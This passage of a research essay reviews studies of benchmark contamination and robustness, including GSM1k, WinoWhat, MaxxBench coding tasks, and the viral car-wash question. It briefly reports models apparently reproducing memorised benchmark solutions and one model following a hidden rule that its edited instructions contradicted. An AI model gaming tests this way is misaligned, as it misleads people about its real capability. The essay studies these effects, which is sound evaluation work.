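Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady scores of the leading models. The models' developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only its largest model.

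A little algebra supports them. Let a be the share of new problems that a model can solve, and suppose that it has also memorised the answers to a share m of the published problems, regardless of whether it could have solved them. Memory helps only with problems it would otherwise get wrong, so

published score = a + m × (1 − a)

and the drop on fresh items is m × (1 − a). A model that can solve half the problems and has memorised half the answers will drop by 25 points. If it can solve 93 per cent, the same amount of memorising produces a drop of only 3.5.

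By this formula, Math-Shepherd's drop corresponds to memorising about 29 per cent of the published answers. Given sampling error, GPT-4o could have memorised about as many without the test detecting it. So a steady score on fresh items is good evidence of skill at that kind of problem, but it doesn't show that the training data were clean. The audit of ERNIE found both memorisation and skill, since the model recited most of GSM8K and also solved 86 per cent of the problems it didn't recite.

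### Memorisation and the size of the drop

To test whether the drops came from memory, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability, a sign of exposure, tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would be a considerably stronger relationship.) Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so familiarity with the text accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the models' rankings.

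Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models are among the exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the test text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded its reasoning steps, and the researchers suspect that this grader passed on information about how to solve GSM8K's problems, but not the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet their scores hardly dropped.

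The researchers suggest two other possible causes. Developers may have collected training material similar to the test, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. Choosing the best version can't explain much, because on a test of roughly 1,300 problems, the best of ten equally good versions would score only about two points above its true accuracy. Similar training material could be the cause only if it resembled GSM8K more closely than GSM1k does, because ordinary practice problems should raise scores on both tests.

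### New questions for current models

GSM1k can't settle the question for today's models. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing it by June 2025, and once a test is public, models trained afterwards may have seen its questions.

The closest evidence on recent models comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. They looked for questions that are easy to explain and solve, and on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. Only about a fifth of the prompts are public.

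The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, which shows that they rarely fail on elementary questions they are unlikely to have memorised. Because the test has no older, published version for comparison, it can't show how much these models gain from familiar questions on other tests.

The prompts come in families of four related questions, and Kelly and colleagues also counted how often a model succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. The researchers present the gap as a serious lack of reliability, which it is for someone who needs the right answer every time. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the models were sensitive to small changes. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and slips at random will get four answers in a row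 right only 89 per cent of the time, so isolated slips would explain most of the gap.

Seventy-three per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so some failures on questions like the one about the mugs may come from misreading the picture and have little to do with reasoning. At the other end of the table, one model succeeded at least once in nearly every family but met the stricter standard in only 18.6 per cent of them, so a single success is very poor evidence of what a model like that will do next time.

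### Twenty-four versions of the same question

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that researchers worry too much about wording. They think a model that has mastered a task will give the same answer however the question is worded.

The researchers tested nine models on six datasets, whose tasks ranged from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They took 100 questions from each dataset and presented each one in 24 ways, for about 130,000 answers in all. The variations included paraphrasing the question, changing the worked examples before it, raising the temperature, replacing spaces with tabs and adding a random string of characters.

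The researchers called a model consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. They plotted the share of consistent questions against accuracy for each model on each dataset. The points lay close to a straight line, and accuracy accounted for 92.4 per cent of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where every model's accuracy was between 95 and 97 per cent, consistency ranged from 81 to 94 per cent.

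Accurate models must be somewhat consistent, since two right answers to the same question agree. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated what would happen if a model had the same independent chance of success on each version. At 96 per cent accuracy, the chance of 24 right answers in a row is

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

The models were far more consistent than that, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that getting one version of a review right makes a model no more likely to get the next version right. If a model always gets the same 96 reviews right and the same four wrong, its accuracy is 96 per cent and its consistency is 100 per cent. Beating the baseline shows that some reviews are reliably easier for a model than others, which is to be expected.

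The finding is still useful because consistency need not track accuracy. The consistency measure counts agreement whether or not the answer is right, so a model that called every review positive would score 100 per cent on consistency and about 50 per cent on accuracy. If models were often consistently wrong in this way, the points wouldn't lie near a line. Evidently the models were mostly inconsistent on the datasets where their accuracy was low.

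The 92.4 per cent figure also depends on the wide range of datasets. Accuracy is a much poorer guide to consistency when comparing two models on the same task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78 per cent of the questions and the smaller on 56 per cent. On MMLU, a six-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report these cases but treat them as modest compared with the overall trend.

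A similar trend appears in ToRR, an older collection of ten datasets about reading tables. The correlation between accuracy and robustness across its datasets was 0.91. In ToRR, models mostly have to write an answer instead of choosing one, so the trend isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

The researchers conclude that measuring robustness may deserve less attention, and that models are already dependable enough to use on older tasks. They acknowledge that they tested no closed models, because of the cost, and made only light changes that kept the meaning. They did not try adversarial rewording or changes that alter the answer.

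A further problem is that "mastery" here means a high score on a published dataset, and IMDB, BoolQ and MMLU have been public for years. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think contamination is unlikely to explain results that hold across 24 versions. But a model that has learned the answer to a question will often still give it when tabs replace spaces, and may well give it for a paraphrase of the question. We would therefore expect high accuracy and consistency both from a model that has mastered the task and from a large model that was trained on the questions many times. The study gives good reason to expect that a model with a very high score will keep its answers when someone lightly rewords the same questions, but it doesn't show how the model will do on other questions.

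Even that consistency is too low for some uses. On film reviews, an easy and saturated task, the most consistent model gave at least one conflicting answer on 6 per cent of the questions.

### WinoGrande with the blank at the end

Heavier rewording produced a different result. In WinoGrande, models fill a blank with one of two nouns. *WinoWhat*, from the University of Antwerp, rewrote the public validation questions so that the blank always comes last. Five language models proposed versions of each sentence, and the researchers picked the best one and corrected 433 of the chosen versions by hand.

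All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the rewritten questions than on the originals. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 per cent, and the middle-sized Gemma 2 from 74 to 68.

The WinoGrande questions and their answers are public, so models could have memorised them. The Antwerp researchers checked for this in two families of models whose training data they could search. They found no WinoGrande validation questions in the data for Pythia, yet its largest version fell from 63 to 52 per cent. The data for the first Llama models contained 22 of the 1,267 questions, mostly because academic papers had quoted them as examples. The models did not score significantly better on those 22, though this is a weak test with so few questions. Even if a model had answered all 22 from memory, its total score would have risen by less than one point.

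The researchers also rewrote 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, and 100 from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, which has been all over the web for years. Averaged over the ten models, the scores were:

| Questions | Original wording | Rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande test set (answers private) | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (widely published) | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 |

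Scores fell by an average of 9.3 points on the public validation questions, practically the same as on the private ones. So having the answers online made no visible difference to how much the models' scores fell on WinoGrande.

Models scored 14 points higher on the Winograd schemas in their original wording than on WinoGrande's test questions, but this advantage disappeared when the schemas were reworded. That is consistent with models having memorized the well-known sentences, though the samples are small and the rewording may also have removed other helpful cues.

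Models lost nine points even on questions they had probably never seen. *WinoWhat* suggests that the original scores relied on quirks of the dataset, but it also scored the answers differently. For the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, the usual method puts each noun in the blank and measures the probability the model gives to the words that follow, such as "is too big". In the rewritten version nothing follows the blank, so *WinoWhat* compares the probabilities of the nouns themselves, which also depend on how common each noun is. *WinoWhat* presents its method as the better measure of whether a model has worked out which noun is meant, and acknowledges that the method could account for the drop. Without scores for both wordings under the same method, nobody can say how much of the drop is due to the wording.

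Some of the rewritten sentences may also be poor. Three people checked a sample of 100 for grammar and the position of the blank, and 15 of the sentences drew an objection from at least one of them. If the best Llama 2 model had to guess on 15 per cent of the questions, that would account for about four of the eight points it lost.

### A transparent bag of popcorn

Changing the answer avoids the scoring problem, because researchers can ask and mark both versions in the same way. A well-known example comes from tests of whether models can track what people believe.

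In the standard story, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The question is what Sam thinks is in the bag, and the right answer is chocolate. To get it by reasoning, a model has to keep the contents of the bag separate from Sam's beliefs about them. By early 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer questions about such stories correctly.

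In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) altered a test in which Sam looks at an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In one version he made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn and should believe that the bag held popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when Ullman left the bag opaque but said that Sam couldn't read.

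The standard story could not have revealed this, because reasoning about what Sam can see gives the answer "chocolate", and so does a learned rule that the person in such a story always believes the label. The two give different answers only when the label conflicts with what Sam can see. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average score, which seems right for a claim about reasoning. If the model were working out what Sam knows, we would expect its answer to change when the bag is transparent.

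GPT-3.5's failure on the altered story is not evidence about the models of 2026. A pass on the same story would also be weak evidence now, because the transparent bag has been in a widely read paper since 2023 and a current model may have learned the alteration along with the original. Repeating the experiment requires a new detail that changes what Sam knows. For instance, Sam might have packed the bag that morning, or might have a cold in a version where the contents would be identified by smell.

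### Coding tasks with one requirement changed

The same design works for much longer tasks. The company Datacurve made DeepSWE, which tests programming agents on 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. The solutions therefore shouldn't appear in the projects' public code. A hand-written program checks what the finished software does, so a model can solve a task in its own way.

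In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 of these tasks. They changed the requirements or the starting code and updated the reference solutions and checks to match. One kind of change requires file names to be in lower case. An agent that reproduces a solution to the original task will fail the altered one, just as a model that reproduces the answer about the opaque bag will be wrong about the transparent one.

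The Los found that scores fell sharply for many agents on altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on two current models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 per cent on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

Each original task was run four times and each altered task twice. Repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. Depending on how strongly repeated runs are correlated, the drops are between two and four times their standard errors. They are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

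The auditors conclude that leading models may be overfitting to particular benchmarks. That may be true, but both models kept more than four fifths of their original success rate on tasks where a memorised solution would fail. Someone who had inferred from the DeepSWE score that Kimi K3.1 Pro could do substantial programming work would have been right, but would have overestimated how often it would succeed.

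### Is the altered item just harder?

The main objection to all these studies is that a changed question may be harder or less clear than the original, for reasons unrelated to memory. An extra requirement in a programming task adds another chance to make a mistake. A transparent bag with a misleading label is slightly odd, and a reader might wonder why the story mentions the label.

The MaxxBench figures fit this objection fairly well. DeepSeek's altered score is 82 per cent of its original score, and Kimi's is 81 per cent. If neither model had ever seen DeepSWE, and the alterations simply added a step that each got wrong a little less than one time in five, the results would look much the same. A general increase in difficulty would make both models lose about the same proportion of their successes, but so would similar exposure to DeepSWE.

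The most familiar way to separate the two explanations is to give both versions to people, as Zhang and colleagues did. For Ullman's story, this would mean asking some people about the opaque bag and others about the transparent one. If people do equally well on both, the alteration isn't confusing in itself. The altered version may still be harder for a model, since people and models don't find the same things difficult. Also, a check with 14 people will detect only large differences.

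Comparing models avoids this problem. GSM1k is convincing mainly because models with similar published scores performed differently on the new problems. For MaxxBench, the equivalent would be an agent that matched Kimi on the original tasks and kept its score on the altered ones. A model from before DeepSWE's release would also work, if it could solve a reasonable share of the tasks.

It also helps to make harmless changes of the same size. The story could say that the bag is made of brown paper, which adds as many words as saying that it is transparent but doesn't change the answer. If a model gets the paper bag right and the transparent bag wrong, the extra sentence didn't cause the mistake. Likewise, some programming tasks could add a requirement that the original solution already meets.

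People writing a new test can deal with the problem in advance. They write two versions of every question, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other private. Neither set will be harder on average, however odd some of the questions are, so if a model later does better on the published set, the difference must come from exposure or chance. This method requires twice as much writing, and it can't help with tests that are already public.

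Wrong answers to altered items are often the best evidence of whether a model is recalling the original. If models are recalling the original version of Ana's library question, they should keep giving its answer, 3, whereas if the altered version is merely harder, their wrong answers should vary. GPT-3.5's mistake about the transparent bag matched the original answer, but popcorn and chocolate were the only plausible answers, so it had little chance to make a different mistake.

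The check is more powerful for programming tasks because they leave far more ways to fail. Researchers could run every submission that failed an altered MaxxBench task against the original task's tests. If a submission passed, the agent would have solved the original problem instead of the altered one. It might have done so because it remembered the original task or because it overlooked the new requirement, and its written reasoning may show which. R40 Research came close to this check on another coding benchmark, when Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a hidden rule that its edited instructions contradicted.

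## Studies of how models answer one viral question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post spread to the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The puzzle may be older, since a blog post called *The Car Wash Test* traces it to a Reddit thread. In that version, the writer lived 100 metres from the car wash but never mentioned wanting to wash a car.

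An item in a large test usually gets a score and little further attention, but researchers have asked models this question thousands of times, varying the distance, the errand and the instructions. They have also compared it with new questions of the same type. This makes it useful for checking how much can be learned from a single right or wrong answer.

### The first results

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published four days after the post, required each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five answered "drive" every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave both answers.

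Some of the correct answers had strange reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten more attempts, it made the same argument but concluded each time that walking was better. The first answer counted as a pass, although its reasoning had nothing to do with where the car was.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and 71.5 per cent of them said "drive". GPT-5 had said "drive" in seven of its ten attempts, so Wunderlich describes it as about as reliable as the average person. But the two figures measure different things, because each person answered once and most would presumably give the same answer if asked again, whereas GPT-5 changed its answer between attempts.

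The people who chose walking may have been careless, or they may have read the question differently. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a critic who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The car could already be at the car wash, or a reader might suspect a hidden complication because people rarely ask questions with such obvious answers. *The Car Wash Test* replies that a speaker would mention any unusual circumstances, so a listener should assume that the car is with its owner. That is the more natural reading. Ambiguity also doesn't seem to explain most of the models' mistakes, because they justified walking by citing fuel, efficiency and the environment, not by supposing that the car was already there.

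### The preference behind the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to find out which part of the question drives the answer. The first version of their study, from March, covered six models, and a revised version added a seventh. All seven have published weights, so the researchers could run them on their own computers and read the probability of each possible answer directly. They put the car wash 100 metres away, worded the question in six ways, and calculated a score at the point where the final answer would appear:

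s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive score means walking is more likely. At 2.2, walking is nine times as likely as driving, and at −2.2 the ratio is reversed.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance across 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and kept the rest of the question the same. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. For the coffee shop, the score should start above zero and fall below it as the walk gets longer. For the car wash, the score should stay below zero at every distance, and they expected it to be roughly flat if the need for the car determined the answer.

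Instead, the two curves had similar shapes in every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97:

| Model | Car-wash score at 100 m | Car wash: first distance favouring driving | Coffee: first distance favouring driving | Average effect of the car-wash errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
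| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

Every model leaned more toward driving when the errand was at the car wash than when it was at the coffee shop. In six of the seven, this effect was too small to outweigh the short distance. Qwen3-4B showed the largest effect and still favored walking by about a million to one.

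GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, but its preference also strengthened as the distance grew. The errand moved its score by 2.5, about as much as it moved the scores of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-32B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B differed in having only a weak preference for walking in general. For coffee 10 metres away, it scored only 0.9 in favour of walking, while the others scored between 4.6 and 26.7, so the errand's modest effect was enough to produce the right answer. Li and colleagues conclude that distance determines the decision and the need for the car only shifts it, so a model that answers "drive" hasn't necessarily taken the car into account.

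They also measured how far the score moved when they blanked out the distance or the goal, made it vaguer, or replaced it with one that pointed the other way. The March version reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. That range matches the results for the last kind of change, in which "100km away" replaced the distance and "buy a coffee" replaced the goal. The comparison is lopsided because 100 kilometres is an extreme distance and buying a coffee is an ordinary errand.

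When the researchers blanked out the phrases instead, distance still mattered more than the goal in all seven models, but the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 37. When they substituted vaguer phrases, the goal mattered twice as much as distance for GPT-OSS-120B, though the vaguer distance, "not far from my home", still suggests a short walk. The revised version sensibly treats these ratios as only a rough ranking.

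### Can a graded preference be reliable?

A preference that changes with distance can be reasonable. At 100 kilometres, the distance and the need for the car are both reasons to drive, while at 10 metres only the need for the car is, so a careful person could be more certain at 100 kilometres. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the car is at home, and would walk 10 metres if it were already at the car wash. That person would favour driving by nine to one, which is a score of −2.2. GPT-OSS-120B scored −2.1 at that distance. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model was weakly pushed towards the right answer or made a sound judgement with some doubt.

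How far the score stays from zero matters most to someone who relies on the answer. A model that always gives its most probable answer will be right at any negative score. A model that chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities will wrongly say "walk" about one time in nine at a score of −2.1. At −7 it will say "walk" about once in 1,100 attempts, however much the score varied at longer distances.

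Two of the other sweeps by Li and colleagues show that a graded preference can give consistently correct answers. One varied the price at a cheap business that couldn't provide the service the customer needed, and the other varied how far someone would have to carry a large purchase home. The scores again rose and fell with those of the control questions, but five of six models in the price sweep and four of six in the carrying sweep chose the workable option at every value.

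GPT-OSS-120B's success on the car wash looks more fragile. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write out a reason, it said "drive" only once in ten attempts. The wording and distance differed slightly, but anyone who had seen only the log-odds result would have expected it to do much better. The discrepancy also limits what the sweep can show about models in normal use, because the sweep reads the score before a model can reason in writing, which may change its answer.

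The model's answers also varied on a related question about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, favouring driving in four of six wordings. This result deserves little weight because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and Li and colleagues list it elsewhere as an example of something a person can't do.

### One hundred new pairs

For the revised version, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, called CORE-100. One question in each pair has a hidden requirement, such as taking the car along, and the other is a small edit that removes the requirement and reverses the best answer. In an example from an earlier, looser set, someone who needs a car washed should drive, but someone collecting a gift card from the car wash's counter can walk. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will get the second question wrong.

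The researchers included a pair in the test only if human raters clearly agreed on the answer to each version. This deals with much of the objection that the questions are ambiguous, but the raters' agreement isn't a fair human baseline because the researchers used it to select the items.

Sixteen of the pairs resemble the car-wash question in that an object has to be at the destination. When the object was needed, ten models gave the right answer at these rates in July:

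| Model | Correct when the object is needed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% |

Other hidden requirements caused much less trouble. GPT-5.4 struggled only when something had to be brought along. It scored 100 per cent on questions about whether a method could do the job, whether a precondition held, whether a business offered the service, and whether the timing or order of steps would work.

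Models made the opposite mistake on the other half of each pair. Across all 100 pairs, they chose the more laborious option between 12 and 39 per cent of the time when nothing required it. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question with a hidden requirement right but made this mistake in 18 per cent of its answers to the edited versions, so some of its correct answers may come from a general tendency to choose the more laborious option. A model with that tendency would score well on a test that contained only questions like the original.

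### Questions about impossible tasks

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used the viral question as the starting point for SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 items. Each item is a request for help with something impossible, and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The requests involve, for example, carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres underwater, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes.

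Experts wrote the first examples, and a language model generated many more from them. Other models checked that each question was still impossible, that it read naturally, and that no ordinary side task let the solver avoid the problem. A strong model then tried to answer each question, and if it spotted the impossibility, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. The final selection favoured questions that had caused the worst failures and kept up to five from each scenario, so the 1,145 items may come from as few as 229 scenarios.

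Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5. Eight models scored below 30 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show how often models miss impossibilities in ordinary use, since each question was included because a model had failed it. The marking is also strict, as a model must point out the impossibility and must not supply a plan or calculation that ignores it. The car-wash question requires an easier kind of answer, because one of its two options works.

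Many answers failed even though the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1 recognised the impossibility and complied anyway in 44 per cent of its answers. Wu and colleagues also report that it complied in 86.2 per cent of the cases where it noticed, but that figure would make GLM-5.1's categories add up to about 107 per cent, even though each answer is supposed to fall into only one.

The researchers took such cases from four models and asked the questions again. When they explained the impossibility, or asked about the bare fact without the task, more than 90 per cent of the answers became correct. They conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppressed it. This is convincing for these cases, in which the models had already noticed the problem. It is much weaker evidence about the answers in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up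 60 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's total.

Wu and colleagues also tried short instructions on two models, and they helped both. Telling the model to check first whether the task was feasible raised scores more than warning it about impossible premises or demanding an explicit verdict. But every SaliTrap item contains an impossibility, so an instruction that made a model object to everything would look just as successful.

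### From 0 to 100 per cent with a different prompt

Jo put the original question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six sets of instructions, 20 times each. With no instructions, none of the answers was "drive". Telling the model to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding details about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 30 per cent.

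Having the model describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised its score much more, to 85 per cent. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Combining the four steps with the user's details and some further background raised the score to 100 per cent.

The model evidently had the knowledge it needed when it scored zero. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected 95 per cent of the answers it had given without instructions. Jo's question was leading, but the four-step instruction contained no hints about cars.

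Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), showed that a perfect score could be as unstable as the earlier zero. With the four steps, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the same steps inside a working interview-coaching product's instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines, the score fell to 30 per cent with one user profile and to zero with another. One answer began "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be there.

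Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to commit to an answer before it has reasoned. The example fits that explanation well, but the long prompt also had the model play a job candidate and changed many other things. Jo didn't remove the instructions one at a time to see which mattered.

Li and colleagues tested whether three prompts help four models tell the two halves of a pair apart. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions needed for the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a clear improvement after they corrected for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek R1 gained four percentage points when asked to break the goal into steps.

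Listing the conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score on their earlier set of 500 questions from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, but its score on the questions with hidden requirements fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent. The improvement came from the other questions. Wu and colleagues' successful instructions need the same check, with feasible tasks added to the impossible ones.

### Retests of the original

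Many models continued to fail after the question became famous. In May, Horrocks reported in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that 21 of 51 new runs failed on a version reworded to say that the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away. Four GPT models gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with extended reasoning switched off. With it switched on, all the GPT models except GPT-5.4 passed.

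Some systems' results changed between tests. DeepSeek R1 failed in April, when it reached the right answer in its written reasoning but then abandoned it, and passed in May. Mistral's default model got two out of three runs right in March, while its replacement got none right in May. Horrocks attributes these changes to updates, which may be correct. But each setting usually had only one run per date, and Wunderlich had found that Kimi K2.5 gave the right answer in five of ten identical attempts. A model like that would often appear to get better or worse between two tests even if it hadn't changed.

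Opper has also repeated the question in polls since Wunderlich's test. With the original wording, walking got 37 of 50 votes in one *I want to wash my car* poll and 28 of 44 in another. In a third poll, where models could answer freely, 22 said "walk" and 12 said "drive". In a fourth, which changed metres to yards, walking got 31 of 48 votes. These totals depend heavily on which models took part, and the polls included some older ones, so they aren't evidence of a trend. They do show that exposure to a famous question on the web doesn't guarantee that a model learns the answer.

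Six models also answered a version that asked whether to walk or "take my car", and all six chose the car. Naming the car as an option makes its role much more obvious. But without these models' answers to the original question, it's unclear how much the wording helped.

### Learning the answer or learning the skill

Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that the car-wash example no longer works because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". The failures Horrocks reported and the later polls contradict this as a general claim, though it may be true of some models. A model that had learned only the famous question should do badly on unfamiliar questions that depend on the same point.

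Many models find such questions hard. Eight models averaged only 40 per cent on the *BrainBench* category that asks, for example, whether to walk or sail to a dock where a boat needs repairs. But Claude Opus 4.6 answered the original viral question correctly ten times out of ten in February and made no mistakes on the 16 new CORE-100 questions in July. The viral post is unlikely to explain the February result, because it was only four days old when Wunderlich published the results. An older copy of the puzzle could have been in the training data, but the July results suggest that the model could do more than recite one answer.

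Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the famous question than on new ones of the same type. The version dated September 2025 never answered the original correctly without help in Wunderlich's or Jo's tests, but it got 69 per cent of the new CORE-100 questions of this type right. Anyone who judged it by the famous question alone would have underestimated it. GPT-5.4 did badly on both, failing Horrocks's version of the famous question in March and May and getting just under half of the new questions right.

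The best models' success extends beyond the famous wording, at least to short questions with two options. These studies don't track one line of models closely enough to show that improvement on the original question caused improvement on others, or that performance on both improved together. The CORE-100 results date from July, so they don't cover models released since.

Horrocks notes that Anthropic's models passed consistently in May but says that nobody outside the company can tell whether the cause was better reasoning or exposure to the question. Li and colleagues likewise warn that exposure may have raised scores on their questions with hidden requirements. Their paired questions offer some protection, because a memorised "drive" is wrong when the errand doesn't need a car, but they are less effective against a developer who trains on thousands of similar pairs.

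Comparing dated versions of a model from before and after February would narrow the possibilities. If the later versions did better only on the original question, training on that question would be the likely reason. If they also did better on new questions, the cause could be general progress or practice on similar puzzles. This comparison will get harder because Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues are releasing their questions too.

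## Evidence from other tests and from problems with no published answer

A model that solves a hundred new questions like the one about the car wash has a skill that extends beyond one viral post. But people who quote test scores usually want to know whether the model can do tasks less like the test questions, such as checking a contract or helping with research. Researchers can investigate this by seeing whether the models that do well on one test also do well on others. They can also set problems that nobody had solved when the model's training ended, so that the model can't have learned the answers.

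### Three tests and two abilities

Researchers who compare scores across many tests often use a latent factor model. It assumes that a few abilities, which nobody can observe directly, account for most of the differences in scores. With two abilities, the score on each test is

score = a × (ability 1) + b × (ability 2) + error

The weights a and b, called loadings, differ from test to test. The error includes anything specific to one test, such as an awkward answer format.

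Suppose that calculation and reading are unrelated abilities, and that three tests depend on them like this:

| Test | Loading on calculation | Loading on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.9 | 0 |
| Word problems | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Story comprehension | 0 | 0.9 |

Abilities and scores are measured in standard deviations from the average. A model at +1 for calculation and −1 for reading should score about 0.9 on sums, 0 on word problems and −0.9 on comprehension. The correlation between two tests across many models is the product of their loadings on each ability, added up across the abilities. For sums and word problems, this is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.54. For sums and comprehension, it is zero.

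Researchers have only the scores, so they infer the loadings from the correlations. Three correlations can't determine six loadings, and a real analysis needs many more tests. The researchers must also name each ability, because the calculation shows only which tests have scores that rise and fall together.

In this model, exposure to several tests behaves like a third ability. If it has a loading of 0.4 on all three tests, every correlation rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Sums and comprehension, which had nothing in common, now correlate slightly, and the analysis may find a factor that affects every test. That factor could be mistaken for general intelligence. The control tests that Spiesberger and colleagues recommend have the same weakness if developers have prepared for them too.

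### Predicting one task from 18 others

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. Models that did well on one task generally did well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up items in a list.

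Larger models do better at most things, which explains part of this agreement. An earlier study of the same public leaderboard found that one factor accounted for about two thirds of the variation and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters. After Kearns subtracted the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size does not explain all of the agreement.

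Kearns then compared three ways of predicting a model's score on a task. Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, estimates five abilities that depend partly on the model's size, and includes a separate error for each task. Observational scaling laws reduce the scores to five numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible, without separating out error. The simplest method uses size alone. Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted the link between those abilities and the missing task on the lowest 80 per cent of its scores, and predicted the top 20 per cent.

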